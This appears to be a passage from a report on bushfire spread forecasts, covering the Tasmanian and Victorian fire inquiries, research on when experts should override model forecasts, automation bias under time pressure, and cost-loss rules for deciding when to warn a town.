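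The Tasmanian Bushfires Inquiry's main argument was that the consequences of a fire in Dunalley "ought to have outweighed doubt on the probability of it occurring". It held more generally that the fire service should act on a simulation that shows a serious consequence, even if the probability is in doubt. This is persuasive for Dunalley, because a warning would have done far less harm than a fire could have done to an unwarned town. As a general rule it is incomplete, because it sets no threshold for how unlikely the harm must be before officers can leave out a warning. The fire service recorded 66 bushfire incidents between 3 and 5 January, and on such days simulations that run each fire unchecked for a whole afternoon may show many of them reaching houses. Elsewhere in its report, the inquiry acknowledged that a risk-averse service would issue more warnings, perhaps unjustified ones, and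 do less firefighting.

The argument is also stronger for warnings than for moving crews. The incident controller said he had too few crews to station any on the peninsulas in advance, and the chief officer said nobody knew where the several fires would go. Unlike sending crews to Dunalley, sending a warning there would not have taken crews from other fires. At Lake Repulse, police patrols personally warned most residents in the fire's path and told some to leave. The inquiry cited this as an example of what officers could have done, but did not say they should have done the same.

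Trust in forecasts seems to have grown since, at least in Victoria. Begg and colleagues interviewed officers there after the 2019–20 season and found that they generally had high trust in analysts' forecasts. Their trust in a particular forecast depended partly on whether they thought the analyst had fireground experience and knew the country. Many valued a prompt forecast over an accurate one. But trust and speed are not enough. At Dunalley, the forecast was available the evening before and still needed someone whose job was to turn it into a warning.

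### Victoria in January 2026

The next inquiry concerns Victoria, a state with much more experience of simulators. Fires began there on 5 January 2026, and on 9 January the fire danger rating reached Catastrophic, the highest level. That summer's fires burned more than 440,000 hectares, destroyed 451 homes and killed one person. A committee of the state's upper house published its findings in July in *The 2026 summer fires across Victoria* (Parliament of Victoria, 2026).

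The committee said that it had little time and could not draw on much technical evidence. Its work is therefore a poor basis for judging whether the simulators were right, but its testimony from people in the burned districts gives a good picture of how warnings reached the public. The government has asked the state's Inspector-General for Emergency Management for a full review.

The committee's discussion of emerging technologies is mostly about detecting fires. Victoria was testing cameras on eight of its 80 fire towers, with software that detects smoke and alerts an operator, and had two more cameras that it could move to higher-risk areas. The committee concluded that such tools can improve detection but cannot replace existing methods. It heard that terrain, cloud and distance limit what the cameras can see, and that relying too heavily on technology could create false confidence. Faster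 detection should give forecasters an earlier ignition point, but cameras don't improve the wind or fuel data.

The committee proposed the same test for fire simulation, weather modelling, radios and dispatch systems. A technology adds to readiness if it has been validated, is part of operating doctrine, has trained users, works with other systems, and is connected to people and resources that can act on its results. The committee did not regard buying a system or finishing a trial as an achievement in itself.

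Dunalley shows why a test like this is useful. The forecast was accurate, but predictive modelling was new to the incident management teams, and in practice nothing connected it to the people writing warnings. The system would have failed the committee's test on at least two counts. However, the test requires validation without specifying what result would be good enough, the same gap researchers found when they tried to set benchmarks for Australian simulators.

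On 8 January 2026, a deputy incident controller told a community meeting about the Longwood fire that crews had failed to control it that day, and added, "Tomorrow, we've got no chance." The fire went on to burn more than 132,000 hectares. This forecast came without a map, but it gave people a day's notice in plain words, which Dunalley lacked. The quotation comes from a submission by the state government, which had an interest in showing that officials warned people well. A meeting also reaches only the people who attend it.

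According to a local group's timeline, the Natimuk fire travelled 11.7 kilometres in its first hour on 9 January. At that speed, a fire covers four to six kilometres in the 20 to 30 minutes allowed for an analyst's rough map, but less than a kilometre in the two to five minutes an automatic simulation takes. For fires this fast, commanders have to decide using the first automatic map, before anyone has had time to correct it, or without a map.

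### Warnings in January 2026

Victorian agencies issued 291 warnings on 9 January, more than on any previous day, and 1,798 warnings for bushfires and grassfires between 1 December and 1 February. The committee found that the VicEmergency phone app worked very well for reaching many people quickly, and thought it probably helped keep deaths low.

Individual messages were less satisfactory. At Barongarook, in the Otway Ranges, a resident described a message telling people to evacuate and another soon afterwards saying they could return. The chief executive of Colac Otway Shire called the sequence of warnings a "whiplash". The shire reported overlapping warning areas with conflicting information, and differences between the advice from the control centre and that on the app. The reversal at Barongarook could have come from a new forecast, from two officers drawing areas differently or from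 a simple mistake, and the testimony does not show which. Residents had no way of knowing whether the later message reflected better information.

People at the hearings in Alexandra and Harcourt wanted warnings to say more about what the fire was doing and what they should do. The Parliament of Victoria recommended better messages, public consultation on their wording and more teaching about how to read them. In some places the fires had cut power and damaged communications, and the warning app stopped working when people needed it, so the wording made no difference. The committee called heavy reliance on one electronic platform a single point of failure.

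The committee also credits years of advice to leave early for the difference between one death in 2026 and the toll of 2009. This is plausible, and the fire service chiefs agreed, but the two summers had different fires in different places, and some of the people judging the advice had promoted it. The comparison is even weaker evidence about forecasts. The Tasmanian Bushfires Inquiry was more careful about the fires it examined, warning that the absence of deaths did not by itself show that the emergency arrangements had worked well. Dunalley supports this warning, since nobody died there even though the forecast was used poorly.

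### Sorting the cases

The cases with a recorded forecast are unevenly divided among four types, according to whether the forecast was right and whether commanders acted on it.

| Type | Case | Forecast and response | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and used | Gracemere, Queensland, 2018 | A simulator indicated that the fire could reach the town, and authorities evacuated it | A research centre with a stake in the simulator |
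| Right and not used | Dunalley, 2013 | The simulated arrival was 25 minutes early; officers did not base warnings to the town on it | An official inquiry |
| Right and not used | Kilmore East, 2009 | Officers predicted by hand most of the places where people died; the warning came hours later | An official inquiry |
| Wrong and followed | No case among these fires | | |
| Wrong and corrected | No case among these fires | | |

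The table omits the Victorian fires of 2026 because the committee's evidence does not link a particular forecast to a particular decision. The blank rows do not show that such cases are rare. Official reviews also followed the fires at Wye River in Victoria (2015), Waroona and Yarloop in Western Australia (2016), across New South Wales (2019–20), at Hermits Peak in New Mexico (2022) and in Los Angeles (2025), and some of them may document forecasts that were wrong.

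Even Dunalley does not fit into one row, because the forecast was right about the head of the fire and wrong about its flanks. The error about the flanks seems to have done no harm, because warnings had named Connellys Marsh and Primrose Sands since 12.25 pm. But nobody appears to have compared the forecast with the fire and corrected it. The warnings were right about the flank for other reasons, so they should not count as a successful override.

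The closest case in the Tasmanian evidence to people following a wrong prediction involved a text message. On 5 January, during a separate fire near Bicheno, the fire service told people in "South Bicheno" to move south because the fire would arrive in 30 minutes. The description covered too large an area, and some people who had been safe drove south towards the fire. The service then sent a second message that defined the area by a river. The service had wrongly described who was in danger, not wrongly predicted the fire, but the case shows how quickly people can act on an error and how important it is that someone notices it.

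### Why inquiries cannot give a rate

Governments order inquiries after disasters, so overrides that go badly are far more likely to leave a public record than overrides that go well. If a commander warns a town that the forecast showed as safe and the fire then arrives, the warning may leave little to investigate. If a commander ignores a forecast that a fire will reach a town and it never does, there is no disaster and so no inquiry. Nobody can therefore work out from inquiry records how often commanders are right to override.

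No inquiry collects the number of harmless overrides, which a reader would need to tell a sound practice from a dangerous one. For example, two fire agencies could each have ten overrides in a decade that ended in disaster and an inquiry. If commanders overrode forecasts 200 times in the first agency and 30 times in the second, 5 per cent of overrides would have gone badly in the first and a third in the second, but the inquiries would look the same.

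The same problem affects forecasts that commanders followed. Trusting a forecast that underestimates a fire can also end in disaster, but people may later describe the fire as unforeseeable. An inquiry is more likely to dwell on a correct forecast that officials ignored, because it shows that somebody could have known. The Tasmanian inquiry examined three of the 66 fires closely, and its discussion of forecasting focused on one of them. If simulations of some of the other fires had wrongly shown towns burning, and officers had sensibly ignored them, readers would have had little chance of learning about it.

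When a simulator shows a fire reaching a town and crews stop it on the way, a good forecast looks like a false alarm. The Tasmanian Bushfires Inquiry observed that when emergency services prevent harm, people often conclude that the risk was never real.

The inquiry found no full record of what officers decided during the fires, partly because of the speed of events and partly because of individual habits. On the morning of 4 January, the only plan in force for the Forcett fire was in the fire commander's head. An officer who doubts a forecast map and says nothing has overridden the forecast, but an inquiry can learn of it only if the officer remembers and chooses to say so. The inquiry also warned that hindsight distorts judgements about what was realistic at the time.

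False alarms are the hardest errors to find in this record, although they do harm. During the 2026 fires, inaccurate reports that the coastal town of Lorne was affected led visitors to cancel. According to the local council, traders lost an average of two weeks of peak January business, and bookings for April fell by 31 per cent. The Parliament of Victoria recorded these losses as economic damage from the fires. It also heard that repeated warnings wear people out, so they hesitate to leave after several periods of high danger.

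This bias would make an agency that learned only from inquiries steadily readier to warn, because it would study the warnings it had failed to give and hardly ever the ones it had given needlessly. It could not learn from the inquiries when it was warning too often.

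## When human corrections improve a forecast, and what time pressure does to them

Inquiries cannot show how often overriding a forecast helps, because nobody records the overrides that did no harm. Psychologists, business researchers and weather services have measured this in their own fields by comparing forecasts before and after people changed them. The model's forecast was better more often than experienced officers might expect, but the comparisons also show which corrections tend to help.

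### Why formulas often beat experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways to predict what a person will do. A clinician studies the person's file, often after an interview, and forms an opinion. A statistician puts a few facts from the file into a formula fitted to past cases. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of outcomes such as success at college and return to crime. The formulas did better in almost all of them, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

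An incident controller who always follows the more accurate of two methods will make fewer mistakes over a career, even though every fire is different. Some psychologists thought statistical formulas did not apply to individuals. Gordon Allport argued that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, because every person is different. A controller could likewise object that a simulator's average record has no bearing on the fire in front of them, but somebody still has to choose what to do about that fire.

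Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, attribute much of the formulas' advantage to consistency. Kahneman had long studied errors of judgement and Klein the skill of experts, and they wrote the paper to find out where they disagreed. They describe an experiment by Lewis Goldberg, who asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality-test scores. Goldberg then built a statistical model of each clinician that weighted the scores as the clinician seemed to. On new patients, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model contained only the clinician's own knowledge, so its advantage must have come from applying that knowledge consistently.

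A later review by William Grove and others covered 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas did better than the clinicians in 63 of them and worse in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

This evidence only partly supports deferring to a fire simulator. Grove's review left out weather forecasting, the field closest to fire. The formulas it covered were fitted to past cases like those they predicted, whereas a simulator calculates a fire's spread from equations and a weather forecast. Kahneman and Klein list conditions that a formula must meet before it can replace human judgement, including a body of similar cases and little chance that circumstances will change. Ordinary grass and scrub fires come closer to meeting these conditions than a fire on the worst day of a decade.

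The finding about consistency probably applies to fire analysts too. An analyst who knows that a crown-fire equation underpredicts how fast a fire spreads may increase the predicted speed by a third one afternoon and by half the next, or forget the correction on a busy day. An agency could instead build a fixed correction into the program, which would keep the analyst's knowledge and remove the variation.

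### The broken leg

Meehl allowed one exception to following the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg. The formula does not account for broken legs, because they are too rare to appear in the data, so anyone who knows about the injury is right to overrule the formula.

People too often think they have found a good reason to override a formula. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reported that when clinicians were free to depart from a formula, they wrongly changed more conclusions than they rightly changed.

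A real broken leg is an observed fact that the formula has not already counted and that has a large effect in an obvious direction. It could be that a crew sees established fire three kilometres beyond the mapped edge, or that a weather station records at four o'clock a wind change that was forecast for six. An officer's belief that fires in the district never cross the river is much weaker evidence, because the fuel map may already show the river and the belief may rest on a few fires that burned in mild weather.

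Programs differ in which facts they account for. Vesta Mk 2, for example, allows for spot fires, while Prometheus leaves them out. An officer who does not know how the map was made has to ask the analyst what it includes.

Broken-leg cases are also much more common in wildfire than in Meehl's studies, because a severe fire is likely to involve mass spotting or another process that most simulators leave out. Most of these omissions make the forecast understate the fire, so on a severe fire day, facts missing from the simulator will justify an override towards caution more often than one towards reassurance.

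### How fire commanders decide

Klein's work began with people who had no formula to follow. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers from fire departments in Ohio and Indianapolis who averaged 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over each of the 156 points at which an officer could have done something else.

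The researchers had expected the officers to describe choosing between options, but they found evidence of this at fewer than 12 per cent of the decision points. The officers made 78 per cent of the decisions in under a minute. At most points they recognised the fire as a familiar type and knew the usual response, and they rarely felt that they were making decisions. According to Kahneman and Klein, officers who doubted the usual response imagined carrying it out, changed it if they foresaw a problem, and looked for another only if they could not fix it.

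One officer led a crew into a burning house, found what looked like the source of the fire at the back and put water on it. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. The officer did not know what was happening but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues suggest that the decision was a response to an unusual combination of heat, noise and the effect of the water.

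The study is good evidence of how experienced officers decide but weak evidence that they decide well. The researchers said they were interested in how the officers made decisions, not whether the decisions were correct, and they found some errors of judgement. The accounts relied on memory, sometimes of incidents more than five years old. Nearly all the incidents were fires in buildings, and none of the officers had a forecast to compare with their own reading of the fire, so the study cannot show whether their judgement would have been more accurate than a forecast.

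One of the fires, at an oil pumping station, took a week to put out and was unlike anything the local officers had seen. They made their decisions there differently:

| How the officer decided | Other incidents (134 decisions) | Pumping station (22 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and acted | 117 | 10 |
| Compared options | 10 | 8 |
| Worked out a new response | 7 | 4 |

Officers relied on recognition for 87 per cent of their decisions at the other incidents and 45 per cent at the pumping station, where they conferred in groups and eventually brought in consultants. They also had more time there, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the difference came from the unfamiliar fire and how much from its slower pace. An extreme wildfire is the worst combination because it is as unfamiliar as the pumping station fire and as urgent as a house fire.

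### When to trust an experienced officer's judgement

Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. Nurses who recognise infections in newborn babies before blood tests detect them meet both conditions, while stock pickers do not meet the first. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

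Kahneman and Klein count firefighting among the environments of "fairly high validity", meaning that its cues are fairly reliable. Extreme wildfires seem to partly fit this description. A wind shift, a change in the smoke column or many spot fires merging all indicate what the fire is about to do, but less precisely than the cues in a burning house, because the outcome also depends on weather many kilometres away.

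Extreme fires fail the second condition more clearly because they are so rare that an officer could work for years without commanding a response to one, as Queensland's officers had before Gracemere. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar lack of experience among firefighters facing a skyscraper fire after unexpected damage to the frame's heat shielding.

Feedback also depends on the job. A crew leader who expects a flank to flare up finds out within minutes. An incident controller who decides against warning a town may never find out whether the decision was sound. If the town survives because a crew stopped the fire or the wind dropped, the controller may see only that it survived and trust the same judgement more next time. Psychologists call an environment "wicked" when people learn the wrong lessons from it. Kahneman and Klein's example is an early twentieth-century doctor who was often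 right about which patients would develop typhoid, because the doctor checked these hunches by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands and gave them the disease.

An officer's skill is therefore likely to be uneven. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than hail. An officer may judge very well whether a flank will hold for the next 20 minutes but poorly where the fire will be at six o'clock, after a wind change. This is a reason to prefer the officer's view to the map for the near edge of the fire over the next few minutes, and to be much more cautious about doing so for a town ten kilometres away.

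An officer's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgement is right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt confident about each new candidate. Someone checking an officer's judgement should ask how many fires of this kind the officer has seen and how those fires turned out.

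Kahneman and Klein think that experts can often tell when a situation is abnormal, even if they have no skill in dealing with it. The officer in the burning house knew only that the fire was not following the usual pattern, which was enough reason to order an evacuation. Similarly, a controller who sees that the fire does not match the map has reason to pull crews back or warn a town before anyone has explained the difference. But this mismatch is a poor basis for a new forecast, because it does not show the controller where the fire will go.

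### Measured corrections in business

The largest body of measured corrections comes from companies that forecast demand for their products. A program makes a first forecast for each product, and staff then change it if they think they have information the program didn't use, such as the date of a promotion. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies based in Britain. They also interviewed the forecasters and sat in on the meetings where changes were approved.

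Staff changed 75 per cent of the forecasts on average, and 91 per cent at a food manufacturer. In the three companies that were not retailers, the changes cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Much of the difference between good and bad corrections came from their size and direction. Large changes tended to help, probably because people made them only when they had solid information, while small ones did almost nothing. Reductions helped far more than increases. More than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction, since actual sales turned out lower than the original forecast.

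Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism for the bad increases. They estimate that if the three companies had allowed reductions but banned increases, the improvement would have been more than 20 points instead of 3.6. Part of the gap may arise because percentage error penalizes forecasts that are too high more heavily than those that are too low. The share of increases that went the wrong way does not depend on the error measure, and it also suggests optimism. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) reached the same conclusion in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* and built statistical models to remove the bias.

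Sales forecasters who hope for good news raise their forecasts. If fire officers share this bias, they would tend to override the model by predicting a smaller fire, and those overrides would deserve closer checking than ones that predict a larger fire. But the bias may be weaker or absent in fire agencies, because sales forecasters have colleagues in marketing who want a high number, whereas fire officers who fear being blamed for a death have a strong reason to predict a larger fire.

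The lesson about small changes applies better to fire. An analyst who adjusts the wind speed by a few kilometres an hour until the map looks right is doing what many of the business forecasters did. Fildes and Goodwin thought some of them made slight changes just to show they were doing their job. Small adjustments to the wind speed take time the analyst could spend checking the ignition point, and an error there can alter the whole map.

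At the fourth company, a national retailer, raising the forecasts more than doubled the average error, from 32 to 65 per cent. Staff were often trying to estimate a level of demand that sales would rarely exceed, so that shops would not run out, but they still called this a forecast. Their numbers looked very inaccurate when measured against the most likely sales. Victoria's fire analysts do something similar when they draw a worst-case map. A low threat score for such a map does not measure the analyst's skill, and a controller who mistakes the map for the most likely outcome may send crews to the wrong place. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely result first and allowing for the consequences of being wrong in a separate step.

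Later work gives a less favourable picture of the corrections. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that forecasters' changes typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. It also found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the program lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl had described among clinicians 35 years earlier. Using a statistical procedure to remove the bias from the changed forecasts did improve them, so the staff's judgement had some value once corrected.

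Other studies are more favorable to experts. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews research in which managers at a British healthcare company were good at choosing which inaccurate forecasts to revise, although they were too optimistic overall. In another study it reviews, experienced warehouse planners did no better than a statistical method when demand was steady, but did better when it varied widely. If the same is true of wildfires, an analyst's corrections should help most on erratic fires, and an agency could save time by leaving steady ones to the program. But the planners, unlike analysts of extreme fires, regularly saw the results of their forecasts.

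Companies also seldom record why people changed a forecast. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69 per cent of companies claimed to do so, but none of the four they observed did it effectively. Without the reasons, nobody can tell a lucky guess from a correction based on information the model lacked. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) lists bias, overreaction and undocumented changes among the known faults of manual adjustment. The paper proposes having a large language model adjust the forecasts instead, making only certain kinds of change and supporting each with evidence. A fire agency could set the same rule for its analysts without any new software.

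### Weather forecasters and experiments with AI

Weather forecasting is a closer comparison, because forecasters there correct a physical simulation under a deadline. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, checked many years of forecasts by this US government centre. In predicting next-day rain of an inch or more, the forecasters improved on two American models by 20 to 40 per cent over two decades, and on the stronger European model by 5 to 15 per cent. As in the business studies, their changes to temperature forecasts helped most when they were large (eight degrees Fahrenheit or more).

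However, the forecasters did not beat the best statistical guidance available at about the same time, which combined many model runs and corrected their known biases. Much of what they added was apparently corrections that a computer can make. Most fire simulators don't make such corrections, so fire analysts probably have more room to improve on them. As agencies automate the corrections, analysts will increasingly add only facts that the programs don't receive. The weather forecasters also learned the next day whether each forecast was right, so Kahneman and Klein would expect them to have developed more skill than people who forecast a few severe fires in a summer.

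Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small but reliable 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them helped when people were better than the system and hurt when the system was better. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and the results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

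This pattern suggests that weaker judges overrule a better system too often, while stronger judges can tell when it is wrong. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the AI systems they used were much weaker than today's. With better systems, people will more often be the weaker partner, unless they have information the system lacks. The experiments also cannot show whether an analyst or a simulator better predicts the spread of a timber fire in light wind. An agency could find out by saving both the simulator's original map and the corrected one, then comparing them with how the fire actually spread.

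### What users want in the first minutes

Fire officers cannot wait for that comparison while a new fire is growing. In a survey, Neale and colleagues asked 208 Australian forecast users about an analyst who has only uncertain information about a fire's origin and current location, and who refuses to make any prediction until reliable reports arrive. The refusal was wrong according to 60.6 per cent and right according to 39.4 per cent.

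Twelve of those who disapproved wrote that any prediction is better than none, or something close to it. Others asked for a rough map, a worst case or several scenarios that the analyst could refine later. One officer from Western Australia thought that users could easily correct a bad first prediction in their minds. But three respondents warned that it is hard to reset one's thinking after an initial prediction.

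Research on anchoring, the pull of a first number on later estimates, supports those three. Kahneman and Klein describe asking one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another whether it costs more or less than $30,000. When both groups then estimate the average price, their answers can differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the two numbers. People influenced this way confidently deny it. Researchers have also found large anchoring effects outside the laboratory, in courtrooms and property valuations, though neither setting involves a fire or a limit of a few minutes.

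A first fire map might show a fire reaching a town in five hours, while later reports point to two. If the map had the same pull, a commander who adjusted only halfway would plan for three and a half. This example is hypothetical, because none of these studies measured anchoring on fire maps. Unlike the car prices, a fire map contains real information, so a commander ought to give it some weight.

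The majority may still be right that the analyst should have produced something. A commander without a map will form a first impression anyway, perhaps from the size of the smoke column, and that can anchor their judgment too. A better answer to the three objectors is to choose the first map carefully. If commanders stick too closely to the first map they see, a worst-case map will leave them too cautious, which usually does less harm than leaving them too confident. Analysts would have to label it as a worst case, or they would repeat the retailer's mistake.

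In the same survey's scenario of two fires, the respondents as a group split their resources almost evenly between a distant analyst and a local manager. Those who favoured the manager often described the analyst's work as the product of a computer, although an analyst combines the simulator's result with reports from the fire. Those who favoured the analyst thought the manager might be parochial or might not have seen the latest weather forecast.

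Both groups treated the question as whom to trust in general. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that the answer depends on what the two people disagree about. If they disagree about how dry the grass is in a particular gully, the local manager has probably seen it, while the analyst's map may be years old. If they disagree about what happens after an evening wind change, the analyst has the forecast, and the manager's experience of ordinary evenings is a poor guide. Fifteen respondents who favoured an even split wanted more information first, and some thought the two advisers should talk. A short call would often show which kind of disagreement it was.

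The survey measures opinions about hypothetical fires, so it cannot show that quick forecasts lead to better decisions. Officers who used analysts more often rated the analysts' work higher for accuracy, quality and clarity. Good forecasts may have led these officers to trust analysts, or officers who already trusted analysts may have consulted them more.

### Relying too much or too little under time pressure

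People rely too much on a forecast when they follow it even though the available evidence shows it is wrong, and too little when they set it aside without good evidence. The outcome alone is not enough to tell which happened, because a commander who ignores a sound forecast and is saved by a lucky wind change has still relied on it too little.

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated aids "automation bias". Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave participants a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and did worse on the same monitoring task than those without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice although reliable instruments contradicted it. Missing an event is the harder error to notice in a control centre. A town outside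 the mapped fire area may get no warning because nobody thought about it.

Symon, Neale and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty shades of "great"*, caution that people who assume new technology is better can fail to ask whether it improves outcomes. A controller may give a detailed map from a new simulator more weight than a hand-drawn one only because of how it looks.

Time pressure changes how people decide even when no machine is involved. When Klein and colleagues reviewed the subject in the 1980s, they found only three relevant laboratory studies. In two, people trained in systematic methods of deciding did better when they had enough time, but there was no evidence that the methods helped when time was short. In the third, people became worse at applying their own rules under time pressure. An agency should therefore not expect a controller to work through a long checklist for overriding a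 forecast in the first ten minutes of a fire. A few questions practised beforehand are more likely to work.

Haste also seems to make people accept a computer's advice more readily. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave people between 10 and 25 seconds to predict students' results with help from an AI system, and those with more time were more likely to reject its wrong predictions. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles and found that those who tended to follow the system too readily used its help differently from the rest. Time pressure also changed which kinds of help were useful.

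These findings on time pressure and automation bias come only from laboratory or online tasks. The participants had seconds or minutes to respond, were mostly not experts in the task, and risked nothing if they were wrong. Klein's officers had decades of experience and fought real fires, but they had no automated advice. No study described here tested trained fire commanders with a simulator's map, a deadline and a known outcome, so the size of any effect on them is unknown.

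Haste does not explain every mistake in using forecasts, since officers had most of a day to act on the Dunalley simulation and still relied on it too little. A hurried controller may accept a map unchecked because it is the only one available, while one who has never used a simulator may doubt the map and set it aside, as Tasmania's officers seem to have done.

In the first minutes, a controller can partly guard against both errors by writing down a rough arrival time before looking at the map, using the measured wind and, where it applies, the one-tenth rule. The map has not influenced this estimate, so a large difference between it and the map's arrival time is a reason to telephone the analyst. The controller may also anchor on their own estimate, so the note should include what the estimate was based on.

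Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, which Klein devised for project teams. The team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. The leader reads out a reason first, and the others follow. People find more faults in a plan when told that it has failed than when asked whether it might. In a control centre, the team would imagine that the fire had reached a town that the map showed as safe. Kahneman and Klein explain why the method should work but report no results from emergencies. Operators can spare two minutes on most fires, but the fire at Natimuk in 2026 moved about 400 metres in that time.

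## How sure to be before acting on a forecast or against it

A controller who suspects a map is wrong still has to decide how sure to be before acting. The Tasmanian inquiry did not settle how improbable a fire must be before officers may leave a town out of a warning. Weather forecasters use a simple rule to find that threshold.

### The cost-loss rule

Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain the rule with Aesop's fable. Villagers who run to help the shepherd boy lose an hour's work whether or not there is a wolf. If they stay at home and there is a wolf, they lose sheep. The same table fits a town and a fire:

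| | Fire does not reach the town | Fire reaches the town |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | C | C |
| Do not warn | 0 | L |

C is the cost of acting, L is the loss that acting would prevent, and p is the probability that the fire arrives. Warning costs C either way. Not warning costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages pL. Warning is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than pL, or

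p > C/L

The ratio C/L, the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent, is the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile. For the boy who cried wolf, Roulston and Smith value an hour's work by six villagers at $60 and three sheep at $600, which makes the threshold 10 per cent. The boy should have raised the alarm even if he thought there was only a 10 per cent chance of a wolf, although up to 90 per cent of his alarms might then have been false.

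Suppose warning a town costs 1 unit, in lost work, lost trade and road accidents, and would prevent a loss of 50 units if the fire came. The threshold is then 1/50, or 2 per cent. These figures are illustrative, as are the other costs, losses and probabilities below unless a source is named. Only the ratio matters, so an agency does not have to put a price on a life. It can ask its officers how many needless warnings they would accept to avoid leaving one town unwarned before a fire. An answer of 49 corresponds to a threshold of 2 per cent.

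L covers only the losses the action would prevent. A warning saves people but few houses, so the value of the houses counts towards L for sending fire engines but mostly not for sending a warning. Each action also has its own threshold. A message telling people to pack might cost a fifth as much as an evacuation, and if it prevented the same loss, officers should send it at a probability of 0.4 per cent.

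An agency has good reason to decide before the fire season how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, asked people in a laboratory how much they would pay for warning signals with different rates of false alarms and misses. Participants' offers did not fully reflect the different costs of the two errors, and the best explanation was that they treated both as the same kind of mistake. An officer who sets a threshold by feel during a fire may do the same and warn too late as a result.

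The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, but an agency may care more about avoiding one terrible season. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, calculated the difference this makes for a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, with C a tenth of L. To minimise the average loss, the forecaster should accept needless warnings on 8 per cent of the days when nothing happens. To limit the losses in unusually bad months, the forecaster should accept them on 23 per cent of those days. On Stephenson's assumptions about the forecaster's skill, this increases needless warnings from two or three a month to nearly seven, and raises the share of real events that get a warning from 47 to 75 per cent.

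### Weighing new evidence against the forecast

A controller rarely has only the forecast. Crews report by radio, and weather stations send new readings. Bayes' rule combines a forecast with new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

new odds = forecast odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the town will burn, divided by the probability of seeing it if the town won't. If crews see spot fires beyond the mapped edge in half of the fires that later reach a town and in a fifth of those that don't, the ratio is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5.

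The threshold of 2 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 49. If the forecast gives a town a 30 per cent chance of burning, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43, and the evidence must favour safety by 0.43 × 49, or 21 to 1, to bring them down to the threshold. If the forecast gives the town a 1 per cent chance, the odds are 1 to 99, and evidence that favours danger by 99/49, or about 2 to 1, raises them to the threshold. The report of spot fires would be enough to do that.

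An experienced officer's opinion can fairly easily provide evidence of 2 to 1, but hardly ever 21 to 1. An officer might say "it won't get there" for 90 per cent of the towns that turn out to be safe and 20 per cent of those that burn. That is quite good judgement, and it gives a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of safety. It lowers a 30 per cent chance to about 9 per cent, still more than four times the threshold. The opinion would justify withholding the warning only if the officer were wrong about no more than about 4 per cent of the towns that burn. Agreement from a second, equally skilled officer would raise the ratio to about 20 to 1, still just short, if the two judgements were independent. They would not be, because both officers are looking at the same smoke and probably learned on the same fires.

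The results depend on the ratio of L to C:

| Loss prevented ÷ cost of acting | Action threshold | Evidence needed to withhold a warning at a 30% forecast | Evidence needed to warn at a 1% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4 to 1 for safety | 11 to 1 for danger |
| 50 | 2% | 21 to 1 for safety | 2 to 1 for danger |
| 200 | 0.5% | 85 to 1 for safety | None; the forecast is enough |

Officers who disagree about overriding a forecast may therefore agree about the fire but disagree about the possible losses. An officer thinking of the tourist trade a town would lose in January may use a ratio of 10, while one thinking of a single road out through forest may use 200.

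The calculation works only for evidence that, like the broken leg, the forecast has not already counted.

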